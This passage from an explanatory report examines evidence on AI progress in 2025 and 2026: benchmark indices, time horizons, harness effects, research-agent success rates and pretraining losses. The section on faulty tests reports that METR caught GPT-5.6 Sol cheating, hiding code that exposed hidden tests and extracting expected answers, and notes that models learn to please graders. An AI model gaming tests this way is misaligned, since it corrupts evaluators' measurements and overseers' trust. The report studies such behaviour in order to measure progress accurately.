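METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. If yearly progress is the number of tenfold increases in compute times the gain from each, the gain from each must have risen, because the number had not. METR thinks most of the present acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and Lorica gives the tentative share as about 80%. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI help. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

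That share is hard to estimate, as the surveys show. According to The Indian Express, employees who used the strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice what staff had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Progress in the models had only doubled, so either people overrate the help or their extra output runs into limits elsewhere, such as the compute available for experiments. METR found no significant bottleneck likely to stop further progress within 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

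In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the work (post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. Outsiders therefore rely on METR's judgment about evidence they can't see. METR takes no payment for such work, which makes its judgment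 more credible than a company's own account, but some of its staff disagreed about the findings.

New releases should eventually show whether the acceleration appears in the public record. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagships that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released in the middle two weeks of that month, too late for Epoch's fit. Epoch's line reaches about 170 on 1 January 2027, with a prediction interval from 166 to 176. If Anthropic's scores instead rose from Fable 5.1's 164 in September at 1.9 times their earlier pace of 13 points a year, they would reach about 172 by the same date. That is well inside the interval, so one more quarter of scores will probably not be enough to distinguish a steady trend from a nearly doubled pace.

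## 2025 and 2026: whether the measure changed along with the method

Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons both began rising faster in 2024, but this shows faster progress only if a given score means the same thing throughout. In these years, companies changed how they made their models, and testers changed the software around the models, the tests, and the length and kind of tasks. These changes account for some of the measured acceleration, and the share varies by measure.

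### Two scores for one model on one day

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for it on the same unpublished games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

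The difference came from the harness. In the foundation's Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to keep hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations. ARC Prize tested Astra in both harnesses at every level of thinking effort.

| Thinking effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
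|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

How much extra thinking helps on this test depends on the software used to run it. Thinking effort changes the score by as much as 45 points in the Standard harness but by about three in the adapter, where Astra scores 96.7% even with thinking set to none. More thinking also made runs cheaper, probably because a model that plans well wastes fewer turns, though the savings were less consistent in the Standard harness.

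Both scores are valid. The Standard harness compares companies' models under identical conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter is closer to what a paying customer would use. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, labeled.

Comparing scores across the two harnesses can exaggerate progress. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the widely repeated comparison was Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. On the same harness, the rise was 55 points rather than 92. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake.

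In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed how much the software mattered by running Sol with retained reasoning and condensed conversations. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. If Sol's 7.8% also tripled, it would reach about 23%, still more than 70 points behind Astra in the adapter. Astra is therefore far ahead of Sol in either harness, and comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerates a gain that is still large.

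Such software was spreading before Astra. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls the "refinement loop" the defining theme of 2025. In a refinement loop, a program repeatedly improves its answer to one puzzle using feedback, and in some versions a commercial model makes the improvements. On a chart of record scores, the resulting gains appear to come from whichever model is new. Testers could separate the software's effect from the model's by running older models in the new software, but the twelve runs in the table cost about $360,000 for a single model.

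### A scale without a natural unit

Even if every model took every test in the same harness, it would be hard to say how fast models were improving, because nobody has a unit of ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, explains this by comparing ability with temperature. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase as going from 20 to 30, so people can say that a room is warming faster than before. Exam marks don't work like this. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores 4, but not 50% better.

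The size of the ECI's units depends on an assumed S-shaped curve, which counts a rise from 27% to 50% on a test as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. Another curve would space the models differently, and the data provide little basis for choosing between the curves. Lewis cites a comparison in which the S-shaped curve and a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% each explained between 86% and 87% of the variation in scores.

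He thinks the choice of curve makes little difference to the overall shape of the chart, though, because a model's ECI score correlates at about 0.97 with its simple rank. The index gives good support for the ranking of models and for predictions of how a model will do on tests like those already in it. In December 2024, o1 was ahead of the best non-reasoning model on any scale that keeps the models in order. The index gives weaker support for claims about speed. Epoch AI's figures are 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year after. If each point above the April 2024 level counted as 8/15 of a point, the acceleration would disappear and the ranking would stay the same.

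The same freedom explains why the two most famous charts look so different even though they largely show the same trend. The ECI rises in a straight line, while time horizons grow exponentially. Naam's rule of thumb is that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 15 points a year, the time horizon would double every four months, which is roughly METR's own figure.

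Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719. Lewis points out that if hours were literally a unit of ability, the step between them would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. He suspects that the exponential growth comes partly from how steeply the time a person needs rises as a task gets harder for them. He could answer questions from the multiplication table in seconds but might need weeks for a question from a doctoral exam in mathematics. On that view, steady gains in ability would produce exponential gains in task length. The opposing view is that employers pay for time, so a model that can do tasks twice as long is twice as useful. Lewis grants that this isn't crazy, but says that being able to do eight-hour tasks isn't the same as being able to do a day's work.

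### Whether the bend of 2024 came from the tests

Lewis then claims more specifically that a change in the tests could have produced the bend in both charts. Many new benchmarks came out in 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models. In the ECI's fit, benchmarks released since the start of 2024 separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do.

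An invented example shows how that could mislead. Suppose models gain one unit of ability every year, and each unit adds 1 to the log odds of success on an old test and 1.5 on a new, sharper one. Dividing each test's yearly gain in log odds by its true slope gives a constant pace of one unit a year. If the fit instead uses a slope of 1.25 for both tests, the estimated pace is 0.8 units a year on the old test and 1.2 on the new one, which looks like a 50% speed-up even though the true pace is constant.

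Epoch AI's fit gives each test its own slope but applies a mild penalty that pulls all slopes towards zero and narrows the differences between them. When Lewis removed the penalty, the newer tests' slopes were about twice as steep as the older tests', instead of 1.5 times. If the larger figure is right, the published index could overstate the later pace by up to a third (2/1.5). With the maximum overstatement, Epoch's increase from 8 to 15 points a year would shrink from a factor of 1.9 to about 1.4. This is only a rough upper limit on one mechanism, but it suggests that the slopes alone can't explain the whole acceleration.

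The mix of subjects is a harder problem, because no statistical correction fixes it. If half of an index's difficult tests involve coding, a model that is unusually good at coding will look unusually able in general. Whether that is an error depends on how much weight coding should get, and that question has no correct answer.

METR's original tasks have a similar division. Roughly the easiest quarter are single software actions, and most of the rest are longer jobs made of many steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step job 35% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it 60% of the time. A five-point gain on single steps therefore becomes a 25-point gain on the whole job. Lewis finds that METR's trend steepens at about the point where progress shifts from the short tasks to the long ones.

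METR fits one curve to all the tasks, which has at least one strange effect. Editing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds on every short task it failed lowers its time horizon by about a quarter. Perfect scores on the short tasks make the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

Lewis takes WeirdML, where Epoch found no acceleration, as support for his explanation because it is a single test, with no join between older and newer tests. But WeirdML also differs from the tasks that companies train on, which would explain the same result. He concedes that his evidence is far from conclusive, since tests can become sharper while the index still measures ability correctly. Older tests might also look less sharp because most of the results come from recent models, which score near the maximum on them. He didn't refit the index on only the older or only the newer tests because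 he expected too few results to show a trend either way.

Even if he is right about 2024, a single change in the tests that year can't explain Anthropic's further speed-up after October 2025. METR has separate doubts about that speed-up, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR warned that the company's index covers easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It also said its estimate could be too low if AI automates more of the research.

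### Faulty tests and models that cheat

SWE-bench Verified, the standard benchmark for fixing software bugs, has 500 problems, and a program grades each fix by running tests. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

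These flaws distort the trend in opposite directions. At least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, have tests that could reject a correct answer, so an honest programmer who made no mistakes might score only about 84%. Progress would appear to slow near that level even if the models kept improving at the same rate. Seeing the problems in training raises scores, and can help a model guess the details that a faulty test requires. Without knowing the size of each effect, nobody can tell whether scores from the last few years overstate or understate progress.

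METR ran into a more awkward problem in June 2026, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks. METR (2026) reports that it detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run in the same harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, in place of solving the problem as intended. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

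| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The longest estimate is at least 24 times the shortest, a gap of four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. The middle row's interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data from several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

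METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and partly on the long-term trend. Relying on the trend is a sensible way to judge one model, but Sol's horizon then can't also serve as evidence for the trend. METR's standard method counts every detected cheat as a failure, which lowers the curve, while undetected cheating would raise it.

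Cheating may be a consequence of RL, which rewards whatever passes the checker. DeepSeek's model had similarly learned to produce whatever its graders scored highly. But METR notes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks also affect how often a model cheats.

Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's task set in November 2026, adding much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account of the result. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, slightly faster than the four months of the earlier chart. But Newsroom America describes the new tasks' longer completion times as estimates, and errors in them would directly shift the newest points. If METR's estimates for week-long tasks were twice the true length, the horizon would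 be too long by one doubling, or nearly four months of progress. Measuring the same models on the old and new tasks, where both give usable results, would provide the safeguard that NHGRI had in DNA sequencing.

### What AI does inside the companies

All these tests leave out most of what people do at work. When METR introduced time horizons in 2025, it wrote in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that AI was clearly improving fast in some sense, but that the connection to real-world impact was unclear. It offered task length as a helpful way to understand what models could do, and forecasters have since relied heavily on the measure. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AIs, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The group's *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, depicted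 models completing months-long software tasks by late 2026.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compared such forecasts with records of real work. OpenAI has published its agents' monthly success rates on research tasks of different lengths, and Google DeepMind released a similar chart for one period with its Gemini Argon model. From these data, Naam found the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time and compared it with the length the ECI predicts under the rule of five points per doubling.

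He found about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the tools. The predicted lengths were 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly 6 and 9 hours. The original *AI 2027* forecast was more than 100 times too long. More recently, Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index to estimate 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available models.

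The gap shrinks considerably when the human times come from people equally familiar with the code. METR measures task length by how long skilled people take when they are new to the code, and Naam reports that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. Lewis adds that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as its testers on tasks taken from METR's code. Researchers at OpenAI and Google know their own systems, so some of the discrepancy reflects whose times were used. Dividing by ten leaves factors of about 3 and 4, which benchmark progress would cover in seven or eight months. Naam acknowledges that both METR and the *AI 2027* forecasters had expected some gap, but he argues that it is much larger than tenfold and still growing.

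His claim that the gap is growing depends on the 80% threshold. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, gives success rates for two ranges of task length, enough for a rough calculation at both thresholds. The calculation places each range at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and assumes, as METR does, that the log odds of success fall by a fixed amount each time task length doubles.

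| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is slightly slower than METR's pace, while the 80% horizon grew by less than a third. The 80% figures are less reliable because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than those in either range. The October figure matches Naam's, although his includes an upward adjustment and this one doesn't.

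Flawed requests in real work might well lower the 80% horizon. If 15% of requests are too vague or too broken for anyone to complete, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, but on only 59% of them to reach 50%. The 80% figure matters to an employer who needs reliable work, but it is weaker evidence about whether models are improving more slowly than the benchmarks suggest, because it partly measures the quality of the requests.

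OpenAI warns that its researchers may also have changed which jobs they hand over as the agents got better, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Handing over harder jobs would hide some of the improvement, but learning which jobs the agents can handle would exaggerate it. The average also hides large differences between kinds of work:

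| Kind of task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

The rates for communication, analysis and infrastructure come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and cover August to October. Writing code had the lowest rate, even though programs can check code and companies have concentrated RL on it. This doesn't fit the idea that models do well at whatever can be checked automatically. The tasks probably differ in length, and a working fix to a public project is much easier to check than fast, reliable code for serving millions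 of users. TechRadar also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. A benchmark with automatic marking would miss many of these mistakes.

OpenAI's position is closer to Naam's than to that of the forecasters he criticises. In September, OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026), the first edition of its data, that research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its measures of agent use. The company nevertheless sees no slowdown on benchmarks. iXBT reports that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, against 14 in Epoch's estimate. Over the seven months in the table, that would be nearly 10 points, or almost two doublings by the five-point rule. The implied 50% horizon doubled 1.4 times. The benchmarks seem to have overstated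 the pace of progress in this work by less than its level.

### Fixed budgets, unseen tests and real work

The companies or the testers could already produce three kinds of evidence that would show how much of the acceleration is real.

A tester can compare a new model with its predecessor in the same harness, with the same limit on tokens or money per task, and then run each in the best software available for it. If most of the gain remains under the limit, the model has improved. If it disappears, as most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's advantage did when Ord held answer length fixed, users are mainly buying more compute. The same check applies to development budgets. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. Progress from higher spending is still progress, but a forecaster has to ask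 how long the spending can grow.

Tests that no model has trained on, given to old models as well as new ones, would help show whether the measure changed. New competition problems already come close to this in mathematics. In other subjects, the ECI has to link about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, though a typical model has taken only a minority of the tests. Testers could fill some of the gaps by giving the models of 2024 and 2025 new tests of moderate difficulty. If those models' scores showed the same bend on tests with a fixed mix of subjects, Lewis's explanation would be much less convincing.

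Economists measure inflation by pricing the same basket of goods at two dates. OpenAI could similarly give its March and October models the same sample of researchers' requests, including the ones that failed, after removing any that had entered the training data. Changes in what people chose to delegate would then not affect the comparison.

Trials that compare people working with and without AI measure finished work. Lewis reports that in METR's trials with software engineers, the estimated effect of AI went from making them about 20% slower to about 20% faster as time horizons rose from about one hour to five. He attaches many caveats to the later figure. Both the trials and the benchmarks show improvement, but the horizon increased fivefold, while engineers' speed with AI relative to working without it rose by a factor of only about 1.5.

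## Late 2025 to November 2026: new evidence on pretraining, including OpenAI's published losses

Benchmarks and records of real work measure finished products, which depend on pretraining, RL and the surrounding software, so they can't show whether base models kept improving after the press reports of late 2024. For two years, outsiders relied mostly on what company staff chose to say. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the prediction losses of its base models back to GPT-3.5. Microsoft added one figure of its own, and Anthropic released a similar series on 4 December.

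### What the laboratories said in late 2025

When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, attributed its improvement to better pretraining and post-training. He wrote on X that the jump from Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen, with "no walls in sight", and presented this as an answer to the belief that scaling was over. Google did not give a loss or compute figure.

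Sutskever took the opposite view that month. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was now returning to an age of research. He doubted that scaling up 100 times would transform what models can do.

Mark Chen's account, a week or so later, was the most useful because it offered a cause. He told the journalist Ashlee Vance that OpenAI had put so much into reasoning over the previous two years that it had lost some of its strength in pretraining, and that he and Pachocki had spent about six months rebuilding it. Chen had an interest in saying that any weakness was already being fixed, but outsiders could later check his account. If he was right, OpenAI's base models should have barely changed until about the end of 2025 and then improved.

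### Thirteen base models on one snapshot of code

Pachocki published the losses to support his proposal that companies agree on limits tied to this measure. The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company held out of training, according to Hindustan Times. Free Press Journal reports that he chose it because OpenAI relies most on the losses measured on it, and that he concedes code is a poor guide to the general ability of models as old as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

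Pachocki's post gives rounded values for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The Chinese news site 机器之心 gives several others in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article about Kaplan's reply to OpenAI. The article also gives scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Zvi compares some of the remaining models by their position on OpenAI's chart.

| Base model of | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | AECI of the finished model |
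|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
| GPT-5.2 | close to GPT-4 | about 40% | |
| GPT-5.5 | close to GPT-4.5 | about 42% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0.82 | about 44% | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 46.7% | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48.1% | |

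The probability column is e raised to minus the loss, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens. Low probabilities lower a geometric mean more than an ordinary average. If a model gives two correct tokens probabilities of 1 and 0.25, the geometric mean is 0.5, while the ordinary average is 0.625.

The gain from 40% to 48% over three and a half years applies to every token, so it compounds with length. Over a 100-token stretch of code, the unreleased model gives the actual text about 30 million times the probability that GPT-4o does, since e^(100 × 0.172) is about 3 × 10^7. Used as a compressor, it would store the same code in 19% less space.

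Pachocki ties abilities to points on this scale. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could use chains of thought productively, and below 0.8 OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year when a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results.

That is weak evidence that lower loss caused the better mathematics results. The models with loss below 0.8 also had more RL training, and Zvi points out that nearly everything about the models improves over time, so loss would correlate with the mathematics results whether or not it caused them. GPT-4o and o3 also have almost the same loss in the table, yet o3 is far better at mathematics.

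### The break in February 2026

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two joined lines to OpenAI's series, leaving out the unreleased model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 gives METR's range for the speed-up as roughly 4 to 10 times. On the fitted line, log-perplexity fell by about 0.12 in the nine months to November, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

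Loss fell unevenly before the break. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08, about as much as the slow line shows for the whole period up to the break. Loss then barely changed for nearly three years, except in GPT-4.5. The rate of decline in 2026 was therefore more than seven times the rate in the years just before it.

Joined lines can also make a single jump look like a slope, as they did with Epoch's index. That is less of a worry here, because the loss fell in several steps, from near 0.88 for GPT-5.5 to near 0.82 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and it was lower still for the unreleased model. But the steep line is based on only a handful of models from one year, and the exact month of the break means little.

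Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of line. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when models reach a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50% for each correct token. Starting from GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, the fast line reaches 0.70 in about April 2027, while the old rate would take until the summer of 2029.

Benchmarks show no matching break. 机器之心 reports that, according to METR, the ECI did not speed up nearly as much in 2026 as the fall in loss did, so a given fall in loss has not corresponded to a consistent gain in capability. If the index gained 15 points a year throughout, each 0.01 fall in loss corresponded to about seven points before the break and about one after it.

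Several explanations could reconcile the two series. The gains from RL and longer thinking may have shrunk as RL compute caught up with pretraining, as Ord predicted, while better base models made up the difference. The ECI would then stay on its line because one source of progress had replaced another, as the stitched-curve reading describes. Alternatively, a lower loss on OpenAI's code may be worth less than the sevenfold figure suggests. Timing could also explain some of the difference, since Epoch fitted its line to models released by June and most of the fall in loss came later. However, GPT-6 Astra landed almost exactly on that line in September, which counts against a long delay.

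### Where the gains came from before 2026

OpenAI's figures show that its base models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so its progress came mostly from what it did after pretraining and from letting models think for longer. From GPT-4o to o3, the AECI rose by 22 points while the loss moved by only 0.002. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of any OpenAI model up to then, but it scored 12 points below o3.

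Kaplan found the same pattern in Anthropic's models. The three versions of Claude Sonnet released between June 2024 and February 2025, which he calls 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, all have a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own test text, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. The equal losses fit Ord's assumption that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was developed from its predecessor. They also help explain why progress in ordinary models seemed to speed up before reasoning models arrived. The October 2024 Sonnet improved although its base model did not, so Anthropic was already getting gains from training after pretraining.

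Both pretraining and RL have improved at OpenAI since GPT-5.3, and Zvi calls the fall in loss from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 a huge leap. But the published figures don't show how much of the recent gains came from each. To measure that, a company would have to apply its 2025 post-training to a 2026 base model and its 2026 post-training to a 2025 base model.

### Lower returns or less investment

Three years of nearly flat losses could mean that further pretraining had stopped yielding worthwhile gains, or that OpenAI had reduced its effort on pretraining. The published losses don't show which, because they cover the base models used in OpenAI's products and don't include what each model cost to train.

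Suppose GPT-4o reached about the same loss as GPT-4 with a third of the compute, a made-up figure. OpenAI would then have become three times as efficient at pretraining, but the chart would show no progress. Outside estimates suggest that GPT-4o is smaller than GPT-4. OpenAI also built o1 and perhaps o3 on the same base as GPT-4o, and reusing a base model cannot lower its pretraining loss. Raschka, who argued throughout 2025 that pretraining was merely boring, takes the new series as confirmation that it never plateaued, but he too asks for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis.

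GPT-4.5 was the only direct test of the returns to pretraining compute in those years, since OpenAI trained it with about ten times GPT-4's compute. Its loss was nearly 4% lower than GPT-4's. That is well short of the 11% reduction that Kaplan's 2020 scaling law predicts from ten times the compute, but somewhat better than the roughly 2% that Hoffmann's predicts, starting from leaked estimates of GPT-4's size and training text.

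Even that comparison overstates the returns to compute, because OpenAI had two more years of improvements in methods and data when it trained GPT-4.5, and these should have lowered the loss on their own. Both formulas also describe loss on web text, and code has a different minimum loss. People who were disappointed in 2024 and people who insisted that the scaling laws held could both have cited this number.

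Later evidence supports Chen's account in one respect. He said at the end of 2025 that OpenAI had neglected pretraining and was fixing this, and the loss began to fall a few months later. If pretraining had been exhausted, more effort should not have produced the steepest improvement in the series.

The lower loss doesn't show that adding compute and text still worked as well as before. By Kaplan's formula, going from GPT-4.5's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's through compute alone would take 17 times as much compute, or about 4 × 10^27 operations. That is four times the size of the run that Josh You of Epoch AI had forecast for 2027, so something other than size must have contributed a good deal. Scaling on ordinary web text may have become a poor investment by 2024, and OpenAI may have found a better way to pretrain.

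In a footnote summarised by Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes the steep fall in pretraining loss in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. It did not say how much came from each, but said AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Pachocki expects that contribution to grow. He argues that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, so AI systems doing research could produce a rapid burst of pretraining advances as soon as 2027.

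Experiments by outside researchers suggest that much of the progress in pretraining came from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They measured how much less compute the newer versions needed to reach a given score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better model design and training reduced it 3.7-fold. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, about two million times fewer than GPT-4, so the proportions at a leading company could be quite different.

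### Doubts about the shape of the curve

Toby Ord raised the most basic objection, that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Zvi doubts this but accepts it is possible, partly because OpenAI admits the held-out data is small.

A small sample matters less when every model is tested on the same text, because an unusually hard passage is hard for all of them. Suppose the snapshot holds 100,000 tokens and two models' losses on a token typically differ by about 1. The standard error of the average difference is then 1/√100,000, or roughly 0.003, and somewhat more because neighbouring tokens are related. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is too small to distinguish from that error, but the fall of 0.14 from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra is more than 40 times 0.003.

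The change of tokenizer is a more specific possible explanation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens (an invented figure), GPT-4's 0.91 becomes 0.958 in the new units. GPT-4o would then have improved on it by 0.054 instead of 0.006, and some of the flat stretch would disappear. This would change the results for 2023 and 2024, but it can't explain the break in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

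The choice of test text could affect the 2026 losses. Patel and Han judged their models by benchmarks because they could not fairly compare models trained on different data by their loss on one fixed dataset. OpenAI's series makes that comparison, using code as the test text. Coding became the models' most important commercial use during these years. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as one of the dull decisions that still produce gains. A developer who raised that share would get a lower loss on this test even if the model predicted novels and news no better.

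Newer training data would have a similar effect. Code constantly refers to software libraries, and a model trained before a library existed will predict badly wherever the snapshot uses it. If the snapshot is recent, part of the difference between the 2023 and 2026 models is that the later ones were trained on newer code.

Changes to training can also move the loss without making the finished model better or worse. Kaplan's examples, as listed by 机器之心, include how the learning rate falls at the end of a run, extra training objectives, and test text in an unfamiliar format. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite because it gives Z a probability of zero. Larsen, Lifland and Westover are concerned about companies gaming a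 future cap on perplexity. OpenAI had no cap to evade when it trained these models, but ordinary changes of method could still have shifted its losses by accident.

Google DeepMind researchers said that a low perplexity score does not prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

Microsoft supplied the only outside check on the same text. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its own base model, MAI-2 Base, on OpenAI's test set. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, in the "same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft uses the same tokenizer, so the two figures are directly comparable. The similar result makes it less likely that OpenAI's recent models scored well mainly because they were familiar with the company's own code, since Microsoft's model should then have done noticeably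 worse. A general move towards code and newer data would have helped both companies, so Microsoft's figure doesn't rule out that explanation. It is also a single result, with no earlier Microsoft models to show a trend.

Because most companies use different tokenizers, Suleyman suggested that they report bits per byte, which is the number of bits a model needs to encode a text divided by the text's length in bytes. That length is the same whichever tokenizer is used. MAI-2 Base's loss of 0.819 nats per token equals 1.18 bits per token, or about 0.3 bits per byte if a token of code averages four bytes.

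### Anthropic's curve and the size of its training runs

Kaplan answered the complaint that all this evidence came from one company. His losses are on a different scale from OpenAI's and come from different text, so only the trends can be compared, not the levels.

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
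| Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 | 130 to 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
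| Unreleased | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

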